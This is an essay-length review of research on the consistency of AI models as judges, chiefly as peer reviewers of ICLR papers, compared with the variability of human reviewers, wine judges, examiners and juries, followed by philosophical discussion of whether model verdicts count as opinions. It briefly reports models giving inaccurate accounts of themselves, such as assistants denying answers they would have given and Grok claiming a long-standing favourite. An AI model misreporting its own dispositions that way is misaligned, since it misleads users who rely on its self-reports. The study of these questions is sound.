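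An Area Chair is the senior reviewer who oversees a group of papers. The guidance stressed how selective the conference is and told the model to choose the lower rating when undecided. It reduced the average gap by 1.26 points but left the standard deviation of the gaps almost unchanged, as would happen if the prompt took about 1.26 points off every rating. In the earlier formula for a judge's score, this lowers the judge's general generosity, $b$, but barely changes its reactions to particular papers, $c_i$.

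The average gap can be near zero even when the score for a typical paper is off by almost a full point, because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low. The prompt with the smallest average gap also produced the worst ranking. Qin and colleagues treat the level of the scores, the error on each paper and the order of the papers as separate properties that each need their own evidence. They did not repeat the ratings, so some of the error on individual papers may be noise in the model's ratings or in the human averages.

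### Confident and hedged versions of a paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues kept the review instructions fixed and changed the wording of the papers. They took 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one twice, once in a more confident style and once in a more hedged style, telling it to preserve the claims and evidence. In another pair of rewrites, one had features typical of native English and the other had features typical of non-native English, both without grammatical errors. Six models reviewed every version, and a score above 4.5 counted as acceptance.

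| Reviewer | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged | Accepted only in native style | Accepted only in non-native style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 2.8% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.1% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

As in the swap test, the direction of the changes helps separate bias from noise. Sonnet's changes overwhelmingly favoured the confident version, by a net 18 points. Gemini changed its decision on more papers (25%), but the net effect was only 5 points. It also changed its decision on 22% of papers between the native and non-native styles, but those changes were split almost evenly between the two, as would be expected from its large run-to-run variance.

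Gemma almost never changed a decision, although hedging the text lowered its average score more than Sonnet's (from 7.2 to 6.7, compared with 4.6 to 4.2). Gemma's averages were far above the threshold of 4.5, and Sonnet's were close to it. The number of changed decisions depends on how many papers score near the threshold as well as on how far the scores move.

Some of the preference for confident papers may be legitimate. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. "This may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "this improves accuracy", so a reviewer could reasonably give it less credit. On an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, the hedged versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing the hedges from the hedged versions raised their score to 0.935.

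Admitting weaknesses doesn't seem to lower a paper's ratings much. Guo deleted statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers, and compared the models' ratings with those for the same papers with background text of similar length deleted instead. The papers' estimated standing was about one percentile point lower without the admissions than without the background text, a difference small enough to be chance.

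### Twenty models on undecided papers

A model tested on papers with known decisions may remember them. Given only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 and was right every time. The older Claude Opus 4.6 claimed in its reviews to recognize 11 decided papers and accepted all of them, although its record on similar papers predicted about five acceptances. Guo therefore ran the main audit on ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, after the first human reviews but before the decisions.

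Twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed the same 24 papers, eight from each of three bands of human ratings. They received the main text without author names and had no web access. For each paper, a model wrote a review on the official form, rated the paper 1 (clear rejection), 2 (weak rejection), 3 (weak acceptance) or 4 (clear acceptance), and then estimated its percentile among all submissions. A model's accept share is the percentage of papers it rated 3 or 4.

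Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an accept share of 82%. For the next four versions the figures were 46%, 54%, 17% and, for Opus 5.5 in September, 12%. Human reviewers rated the same papers 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews. Guo then compared the first and last versions on papers that both had reviewed, and did the same for two of Google's models:

| Versions | Papers | Change in accept share | Moved from accept to reject | Moved from reject to accept |
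|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 | 22 (main sample) | −68 points | 15 | 0 |
| | 57 (second batch) | −44 points | 25 | 0 |
| | 183 (random) | −52 points | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 24 (main sample) | −71 points | 17 | 0 |
| | 60 (second batch) | −55 points | 33 | 0 |
| | 60 (random) | −53 points | 32 | 0 |

Run-to-run variance can't explain why the newer Opus version stopped accepting most of the papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted. Rerunning each Opus version on the main sample moved one paper across the line between acceptance and rejection. Reruns moved five papers for Gemini 3.8 Flash and three for Hydrogen, in both directions. A user who asked Opus 4.6 twice would have found its verdicts very steady, despite the change that came with the newer version.

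Of the 11 updates from one model generation to the next, six lowered the accept share by at least 25 points, and the other five changed it by 12 points or less. OpenAI's models had low accept shares throughout, between 0% and 29%.

Changing the prompt did not close the gap. When Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6's rose to 92%. A model that reviews one paper at a time cannot check what share it is accepting. Replacing the standing instructions of Claude Code, the software that delivered the papers, with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's rate to 57% and left all of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged, so a gap of 43 points remained.

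### Finding faults and weighing them

The newer version might find more faults in a paper, or it might find the same faults and judge them more severely. To separate these possibilities, Guo removed the scores and any mention of acceptance or rejection from both Opus versions' reviews of the 22 papers. Each version then rated both sets of critiques in fresh sessions, without seeing the papers. The accept shares were:

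| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques written by Opus 4.6 | 36% | 64% |
| Critiques written by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones lowers the share by 36 points with one scorer and 57 with the other, an average of 47. Replacing the older scorer, Opus 4.6, with the newer one, Opus 5.5, raises it by 17 points on average, so Opus 5.5 was more lenient when both rated the same critiques.

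These two effects don't add up to the full drop of 68 points, because a model's rating of its own stripped critique can differ from the rating in its original review. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the accept shares in the older and newer versions' own reviews, and let $C_{cs}$ be the share when version $s$ rates version $c$'s critiques. Then

$$R_2 - R_1 = \underbrace{(R_2 - C_{22}) - (R_1 - C_{11})}_{\text{verdict}} + \underbrace{\frac{(C_{21}-C_{11}) + (C_{22}-C_{12})}{2}}_{\text{critique}} + \underbrace{\frac{(C_{12}-C_{11}) + (C_{22}-C_{21})}{2}}_{\text{scorer}}$$

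The verdict term captures whatever the stripped critique leaves out. Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the papers in its own reviews but only 36% when judging from its own critiques, so its written criticism was much harsher than its ratings. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 14% and 7%. The gap between the two figures went from 46 points to 7, a change of −39 points.

A second version of the experiment also showed the scorer the paper:

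| What the scorer saw | Critique | Scorer | Verdict | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique only | −47 | +17 | −39 | −68 |
| Critique and paper | −36 | −14 | −18 | −68 |

When the scorer can see the paper, the critique still has the largest effect, but the scorer's effect reverses. Opus 5.5 is now the harsher scorer, perhaps because it detects faults that the critique leaves out. For the two Gemini models, which were tested without the paper, the critiques accounted for 51 of the 71 points.

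Newer critiques are harsher partly because they are longer. After a rewrite into neutral language, Opus 5.5's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the lists for 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. If that is right, Opus 5.5 found roughly twice as many real faults, but the checker was also a language model and did not assess how much each fault mattered. Harsher wording seems to have played a part too, since the neutral rewrite reduced the critiques' effect from 35 points to 24 on a larger set of 79 papers scored by GPT-6.1 Sol.

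Models can also find the same fault but differ on how much it matters. In one paper that had won an award at ICML 2026, four models found the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section. They rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

### The same order with a different cutoff

One Opus version accepted a share of the second batch's 57 papers that was 44 percentage points higher than the other's, but the two versions' percentile estimates had a rank correlation of 0.73. The versions differed much more in how many papers they accepted than in how they ranked them.

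For each version, Guo found the percentile that best separated the papers it rated 3 from those it rated 2. On the main sample, the results were:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median percentile given to the papers | 55 | 45 | 75 | 56.5 |
| Cutoff for a rating of 3 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| Median minus cutoff | +12.5 | −7.5 | +14.5 | −6 |

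Between the two Opus versions, the papers' percentiles fell by 10 points and the cutoff rose by 10. A typical paper went from clearly above the cutoff to below it, even if its rank among the other papers stayed the same. Between the Gemini versions, the cutoff barely moved, and nearly all the change came from lower percentiles. The models gave these percentiles after their ratings and may have fitted one to the other. But when Guo asked for percentiles alone in a fresh session, the two Opus medians were even further apart, at 65 and 41.

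The percentiles also show that Opus 4.6's ratings were inconsistent with its own estimates. A cutoff of 42.5 would mean accepting more than half of all submissions, although the prompt included a reminder that most are not accepted.

A correlation of 0.73 still leaves room for many reversals. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, the share of pairs that two versions put in opposite orders is

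$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the ordinary correlation, here about 0.75. That gives 23%. Two runs of the same version had rank correlations of 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5 on the main sample, which correspond to about 11% and 16%. The ranking is steadier than the verdicts, but someone who asks which of two papers is better could easily get a different answer from the new version, above all when the papers are close.

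Models' ratings are safer to rely on for large differences between papers than for small ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 papers. All three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none distinguished the papers chosen for talks from those accepted only as posters, as human reviewers did. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave accepted papers a median rating of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6, so a 6 from Gemini was typical of a rejected paper.

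A model's ranking sometimes contains information that its verdicts lack. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of Guo's 24 papers a 2, and a rerun reproduced every rating. On a different set of papers, their ratings distinguished accepted from rejected ones no better than chance, but their percentiles did better. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher percentile 66% of the time for Sol and 72% for Astra, counting ties as half.

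One remedy is to accept each version's top 30% of papers, whatever their ratings. On 56 papers from the second batch, this raised the number of matching decisions between the two Opus versions from 32 to 46.5 (averaged over random tie-breaks). Two such selections would match on about 32 by chance. The new cutoffs did not measurably improve agreement with the human reviewers' initial scores, so the added consistency doesn't show that either version was right. The method also needs a pool of comparable works, which someone with a single manuscript doesn't have.

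Guo's audit is a single-author preprint. All the papers in it had public versions on a preprint server, but only 29% of the submissions checked did. The random-sample comparisons followed a preregistered plan. Other preregistered tests will examine whether the models' percentiles predict acceptance as well as one human reviewer's score does, and whether the older and newer versions rank the papers equally well. These tests depend on ICLR's decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

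## How much human judges vary

Critics, examiners and reviewers contradict each other, and sometimes themselves, so a model that changes its verdict isn't necessarily less reliable than a person. A fair comparison has to distinguish disagreement between judges from a single judge changing her mind when she reassesses the same work. Peer review provides the best figures for disagreement between judges.

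### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger one from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that the papers had duplicates.

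| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Cohen's kappa (from these counts) | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. That share would have been 77% if the 2021 committees had chosen papers at random. The disagreement rate across all papers is lower, at 23%, because both committees reject most papers.

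The 580 papers in the 2021 column include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. These count as agreement because both copies were withdrawn. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, though they would probably have agreed to reject many of the 118.

Some of the split decisions were close calls. The senior reviewers could mark a decision as one that might go up or down a level, and if these close calls count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

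The two committees agreed least about which papers to highlight. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, with only three papers in common. As noted earlier, human reviewers' scores separated the talks at ICLR 2026 from the posters, while three models' scores did not. But the human scores had presumably helped to decide which papers got talks, and a second human committee might have chosen different ones.

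Experiments like these are rare because they double the work. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates noise from ICLR's records for 2017 to 2025. In its simulation, two three-person committees disagree at about the same rate as NeurIPS found in 2021.

### How much of a score is personal

Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of paper $i$'s score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how harsh or generous reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s personal reaction to paper $i$. Their estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once $b_j$ is removed, about half of the remaining variance comes from personal reactions, so two reviewers' scores for the same papers should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50.

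They compare this with the correlation of 0.55 they observed between the two committees' average scores, and consider the figures consistent. But an average of three reviewers' scores should vary less than one reviewer's score. Dividing the personal variance by three gives an expected correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42), or 0.75, well above 0.55. Their simulation of decisions also predicted more agreement than occurred. It predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first had accepted, but the real figure was about half. With so few accepted papers, the gap could be due to chance.

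So the personal share may be larger than half. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper, which can bring their scores closer to each other's but not to another committee's.

Agreement between individual reviewers at ICLR 2027 was lower still. Across 36,464 submissions with three public reviews, Guo found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the mean of the other two. If $r$ is the correlation between two single reviewers, then

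$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}} = 0.20$$

which gives an $r$ of about 0.15. The rating scale is partly responsible. It has four points, and 57.5% of all initial reviews gave a 2, which leaves little room for reviewers to rank papers in the same order.

A model's agreement with human reviewers looks better against this standard. Guo set one human reviewer aside for each paper, took the mean of the other two as a reference, and compared it with the third reviewer's rating and with a model's estimated percentile for the paper:

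| Model | Papers | Model's correlation with two reviewers | Third reviewer's correlation with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

A percentile is finer than a four-point rating, but the advantage remained about as large when Guo reduced the percentiles to four levels. The samples are too small to establish that the models are better than a third reviewer, since most of the 95% intervals for the difference include zero. A real advantage would not be surprising, because one reviewer has particular interests and dislikes, while a model trained on many people's writing may come closer to average opinion, which can still be wrong about the paper.

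### The same judge a second time

Cortes and Lawrence's personal term, $\epsilon_{ij}$, combines a reviewer's lasting opinion of a paper with whatever affected her judgment that day. The data can't separate the two because each reviewer scored a paper for only one committee. Separating them requires a second verdict from the same person, preferably without her knowing that she has judged the work before.

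Wine makes it easy to test whether judges score the same thing consistently. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including triplicate samples poured from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group, while another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

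Three verdicts are less likely to match than two, so these percentages can't be compared directly with a model's flip rate. The judges also tasted the three glasses at different points in a long session and after different wines, so the test combines a rerun with a change of order. Still, most of these experts at a major competition could not reliably repeat a medal.

Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Cortes and Lawrence came to a related conclusion about papers, that reviewers were good at identifying poor ones and bad at identifying good ones. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with later citations among accepted papers, but had some predictive value among rejected papers. However, accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which would weaken any correlation, and citations are an imperfect measure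 of quality.

Exam marking is closer to literary judgment, and doubts about it are old. Meadows and Billington's review of marking research goes back to a 1912 study by Starch and Elliott. Sir Philip Hartog directed a well-known British test in the 1930s, which the United Press Association's newspaper report *CHANCE OF PASS* summarized in 1935. Fourteen experienced examiners marked 15 school-leaving scripts that had all received the same moderate mark from the examining authority. They gave the scripts more than 40 different marks. When they marked the same scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict between fail, pass and credit in 92 of 210 cases.

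That is 44%, a little above the 34% to 40% rate at which two runs of Ayyagari's judge models disagreed on the comparisons where their verdicts varied at all. The tasks are too different for the small gap to mean anything, but both figures come from material that left a judge close to undecided. The scripts had identical official marks, so examiners would probably change fewer of their verdicts on a normal pile of scripts, which would range from excellent to hopeless.

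Because of the long interval, some of the 92 changes could also reflect a change in standards rather than noise. A shorter interval has a different problem, since an examiner who re-marks a script the next morning may remember the first mark. A model's consistency is easier to measure in this respect, because the model has no memory of its earlier answer and its developer has usually not altered it between runs.

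### The luck of the draw

A researcher can test whether order affects a model's verdict by showing it two works in both orders. A music competition happens only once, but if the organizers draw the playing order at random, order and ability should be unrelated across many competitions. A link between order and final rank would then suggest that the order influenced the jury.

The Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels, one of the most prestigious for violin and piano, assigns its playing order at random. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that its final rankings were biased against musicians who played early. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) used data from the same contest and also found that later performers tended to do better. Ginsburgh and van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used this effect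 to study why pianists who place high go on to more successful careers. The jury's verdict might help them, or they might have been better pianists to begin with. Over eleven competitions, playing order correlated with the results but not with ability, which let the researchers separate the two explanations.

Human judges show position bias too. Theirs consistently favours later performers, while judge models may favour either position depending on the model and the pair. A juror hears the finalists one after another and has to remember the early ones, whereas a model has both texts in its prompt when it answers. The bias is also harder to correct in a music competition than in a model, because the organisers can't hold the final again in reverse order.

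### People and models given the same change

The wine judges, examiners and juries did different tasks from the models, so their figures show only that human verdicts vary a lot. To compare how much people and models vary, researchers would have to test both on the same works with the same change.

In the Queneau experiment, authorship labels shifted the models' choices much more than people's. People also seem less sensitive to rewording, since Subasic and colleagues report that paraphrased instructions affected human annotators less than they affected the judge models.

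*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) examines the effect of instructions in more detail. People and five open models rated how offensive short texts were, or named the emotion in them. Each task had a basic version of the instructions and nine variations. Each model answered every item 100 times per version, at a temperature of 0.6. Ten people answered each item, and nobody saw more than one version of a task.

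Li and colleagues measured how far the answers under each variation moved from those under the basic version, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. For offensiveness, the results included these:

| Change to the instructions | People | Models (lowest to highest) | Significant shift in people's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "or" to the list of labels | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.10 | No |
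| Ask for care | 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.15 | No |
| Put typing errors in the labels | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.51 | No |
| Capitalize the labels | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.45 | No |
| Reverse the order of the labels | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.48 | Yes |
| Use a coarser or finer set of labels | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.57 | Yes |

People diverged more than the models on average over both tasks (0.32 against 0.22), but probably mostly by chance. Two groups of ten people will give somewhat different answers even when their instructions are identical. Adding "or" can hardly change anyone's opinion, so the human figure of 0.31 in that row is probably close to what chance alone would produce. The other human figures are barely higher, while the models' figures start near zero and rise steeply. Across all the variations, the standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models.

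People's answers still shifted significantly under five of the nine variations for offensiveness and three of the nine for emotion. Reversing the labels and misspelling them each significantly affected people in one of the two tasks, even though Li and colleagues single these out as changes that people withstand better. A request to be careful significantly changed people's answers about emotion but hardly affected the models.

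The design may exaggerate the contrast, because Li and colleagues chose six of the nine variations by their effect on the models, including some of the most disruptive. Variations chosen for their effect on people could have given a different result. The five models were also small or old, and the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was the steadiest. Because each person saw only one version, the study shows how rewording a question shifts a group's answers, but not how often it would change one person's answer. Neither task involved judging the quality of a text.

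### A rerun is not a second committee

Models' verdicts shifted more than people's when the labels or the instructions changed, yet *APRES* found models more consistent than human reviewers. These results are compatible because two runs of one model differ only in noise, while two NeurIPS committees consist of different people, who also differ in general harshness and in their reactions to particular papers. Rerunning a model is therefore like asking one reviewer again, and the equivalent of a second committee is a different model.

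*APRES* used two runs of the same model, or two different models, as "committees" and compared their disagreement rates with the human rates of 23% and 25.9%. Reruns and models from the same family agreed most. Some pairs of models from different companies did worse than chance, so they must have disagreed on more than 37.5% of the papers, since each "committee" accepted a quarter of them.

A judge model compared papers two at a time, and a rating system converted 20,000 of these comparisons into a ranking. The top quarter counted as accepted. The test set had roughly 2,670 papers, so each was in about 15 comparisons, while a NeurIPS paper typically had three or four reviewers. Part of the models' advantage could therefore come from averaging, which removed a good deal of noise before any decision. The models also judged different papers from the ones the human committees had reviewed.

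Other studies show the same gap between a rerun and a new judge. For the Brazilian essays, where two runs of one model correlate at about 0.91, Sunkavalli's variance shares imply a lower correlation between two different models:

$$\frac{60.2}{60.2 + 15.4 + 7.8} \approx 0.72$$

In Guo's audit, percentiles from different Opus versions had a median correlation of 0.77, also lower than the figures for reruns of a single version.

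Decisions diverge further, because judges also differ in where they draw the line. When Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 applied their own cutoffs to Guo's 56 papers, they disagreed on 43%, far more than two NeurIPS committees did. When each model accepted its top 30%, they disagreed on only 17%, somewhat less than the committees. The 17% doesn't prove that two models agree better than two committees, because the papers were chosen to cover the whole range of human ratings, which makes agreement easier. The committees had also accepted nearly equal shares of their papers, so most of their disagreement was about which papers deserved a place.

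The experiments with labels and wording measure a different kind of variation, which is how much the same judge's verdict changes when the prompt changes. A model can vary little between runs and still react strongly to a label. Claude Haiku 4.5's coherence ratings showed a similar pattern with rewording. A person may instead be unaffected by a paraphrase but likely to give a different mark a year later.

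Consistency also has a drawback when many people rely on the same judge. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They argue that if errors are unavoidable, some variation may be preferable, because it can keep one type of paper from losing out every time. If one editor dislikes a novel, its author can send it to another, who may well disagree. If both editors ask the same model, the second is much less likely to disagree.

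## Whether an unstable verdict can be offered as an opinion

People hold opinions even though their verdicts vary. An examiner who would mark a script differently next year can still truthfully say today that she thinks it deserves a pass. A model that picks story A in eight runs out of ten may be in the same position, depending on what an opinion requires besides a verdict and on whose opinion the verdict would be.

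### What makes a judgment considered

The philosopher John Rawls argued in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951) that a moral judgment counts as considered only if the judge has nothing to gain from it, has looked carefully into the facts and feels certain. The judgment must also be stable, by which he meant that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. He didn't expect such judgments to be permanent. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described people revising their judgments and principles to fit each other until the two agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

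David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) defines the standard of taste in art as what good critics agree on. A good critic has sound sense, fine perception, practice, experience in comparing works and no prejudice. To be free of prejudice, a critic must also set aside any friendship or enmity with the author. Hume accepts some variation as harmless. For example, a reader may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty.

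On both accounts, a verdict can change because the reader has changed or has found new reasons. Neither excuses a verdict that changes when the two books are listed in the opposite order. Models have read more than any critic, but the labels in the Queneau study show that they fall short of Hume's standard on prejudice. Rawls's requirement of certainty is harder to apply because it assumes that somebody holds the judgment, and philosophers disagree about who that would be when an assistant gives a verdict.

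### No opinion, only samples

One answer is that a model's verdict is nobody's opinion. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see models as more human than they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go much further, arguing that a model's words could have literal meaning only if they were produced with certain intentions, which a model can't plausibly have. If so, "A is better" would express no opinion, however often the model repeated it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats chatbots' statements as make-believe, with meaning only inside the fiction.

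Flip rates can't settle this dispute, because a model could be perfectly consistent without having intentions, and people's verdicts vary too. The experiments do count against a cruder version of the view, on which a verdict is like a roll of a die. In Slama and colleagues' study, the preferences models showed in pairwise choices carried over almost unchanged into their advice to users. A loaded die can also be consistent, but in Kim and Khashabi's study, models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, which suggests that they respond to reasons, as a die does not.

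There is also some evidence of states that work like intentions. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". Internal activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the new line, and it steered the line towards that ending. But planning a rhyme is different from meaning something by a verdict, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept the finding and keep their conclusion.

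### A tendency across many runs

If a model has opinions, they might lie in its overall pattern of answers. According to interpretationism, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs in a model's internal representations as well as in its dispositions to act. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the more cautious term "quasi-belief" for whatever makes a system behave as if it had a belief. The bar is low enough that, in Chalmers's own example, a robot vacuum cleaner quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

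If a model's opinion is the verdict it tends to give, its separate answers should cluster around one verdict, and they often do. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered moral questions about healthcare ten times under each condition. The median share of runs that gave the most common answer was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. The study compares this with a chance level of 20% on its five-point scales, which is too low because the most common answer would average about 38% of ten runs even if a model picked at random. The observed shares are still well above that.

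The difficulty is deciding which runs to count. If $w_c$ is the weight given to context $c$, meaning a particular wording, order and format, the model's tendency to choose A is

$$P(A) = \sum_c w_c\,P(A \mid c)$$

When averaging a model's verdicts over the two orders of a pair, equal weights are the obvious choice because the order is irrelevant. There is no equally obvious way to weight different formats. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies between ways of eliciting the same preferences, and its design can't be used to determine which way, if either, is right. If the formats measure different things, the average of their results would not describe any of them.

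Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that chooses by predicting the next word is bound to have circular preferences, like those Feng and colleagues found. Someone could exploit such preferences to take the system's money. But people aren't ideally rational either, so the argument doesn't rule out ordinary, imperfect opinions.

A more serious objection is that a considered opinion can differ from the most frequent first reaction. A reader may dislike a novel on most days and still conclude, after thinking about why, that it is good. A model's tendency toward one verdict is a better candidate for an opinion if it persists through irrelevant changes but shifts in response to good objections. It also belongs to one version of the model, because the audits of paper reviews showed that an update can reverse it.

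### A new speaker in each conversation

Chalmers thinks that the speaker is something tied to a single conversation, which he calls a thread, rather than the model or the hardware. Each step of the conversation may run on a different computer, but each receives the history of the earlier steps, much as a person keeps memories. On this view, if two chats produce opposite verdicts on a novel, two speakers disagree and neither has contradicted itself.

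Schwitzgebel considers a possible defence of the assistants that named the octopus as their second-favourite animal and then denied that they would have named it if first asked for their favourite. Perhaps the unusual opening question creates a speaker that really does like crows best. But the denial would still be inaccurate, because that speaker should have answered that it wouldn't have existed if the first question had been different, and that another speaker would have preferred octopuses. If the speaker already existed before the first question, it would have named the octopus, and its denial was wrong. Grok also claimed that the crow had been its favourite "for a long time", although the conversation was only a few lines old.

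Regenerating an answer causes another problem for the thread view. Suppose a user asks which of two books is better, and the model has an 80% chance of choosing A. The user gets A, regenerates the answer and gets B. Both answers continue the same thread, so either the thread had no settled preference beforehand or regenerating the answer created a second speaker. It would also be odd for separate speakers to agree on the octopus so often unless something they share explains it. The obvious explanation is the models' tendencies, so the thread view needs those too.

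Beckmann and Butlin object that a thread can pass from one model to another, for instance when an app sends a harder question to a slower model. The new model has the transcript but none of the old one's internal states, so it must build its own. If the switch came in the middle of the "rabbit" line, the new model might aim for a different rhyme. They therefore prefer to say the conversation contains two minds in succession. After such a switch, a user who asks "Why did you prefer A?" may get an explanation from a model that never compared the books.

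### A character that the model plays

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the assistant as a character and the model as something that can play many characters. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to choose the secret object. A person would pick an object at the start, but the model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. An assistant might likewise have no favourite novel until the user asks for one.

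On this view, tastes should change with the character, and there is evidence that they do. Beckmann and Butlin cite research by Gilg and colleagues that found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much it favours a task. For the ordinary assistant, activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil character, the activity was strong for the phishing email. Congdon objects that if one instruction to play a villain can invert a model's beliefs, it isn't much use to call them beliefs.

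Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is no authentic voice behind the roles. Beckmann and Butlin think this underrates how stable some characters are. In a small preliminary test, they used a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had drifted into presenting itself as conscious. They altered the stored internal states from the model's earlier replies, moving them slightly towards the ordinary assistant, and left the text as it was. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten runs before the change and a language model in all ten runs after it.

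A stable character may still have no view on which of two stories is better. Conan Doyle settled where Sherlock Holmes lives, but not which of two unpublished manuscripts Holmes would prefer. If training likewise settles some of an assistant's answers but not others, that would explain why assistants name the octopus so reliably yet waver between closely matched works. The weakness of this account is that it fits almost any result, since one can always attribute a surprising verdict to a different character.

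On all of these accounts, the tendency matters to a reader deciding how much weight to give a verdict, because it determines how likely the same answer is in another conversation or another performance of the same character.

### Why repeating the verdict is not enough

A model can repeat a verdict while giving different reasons each time, as GPT-3.5-turbo did when it marked factual answers. This may or may not be a fault in a considered opinion. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men praise a wine, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Both are proved right when someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

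It therefore matters whether each reason is true of the work and whether the verdict depends on it. A researcher could test the dependence directly. If a model prefers story A because of its ending, the researcher can substitute a weaker ending and measure how often A still wins, then do the same after weakening a different part of the original story by a similar amount. If A's share of wins falls from 80% to 40% after the first change and only to 75% after the second, the ending probably mattered. If both changes have the same effect, the model's explanation is weak evidence of why it chose A. The Queneau study gives reason to doubt such explanations, because the models' reasons changed with the labels.

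### Can a model report its own stability?

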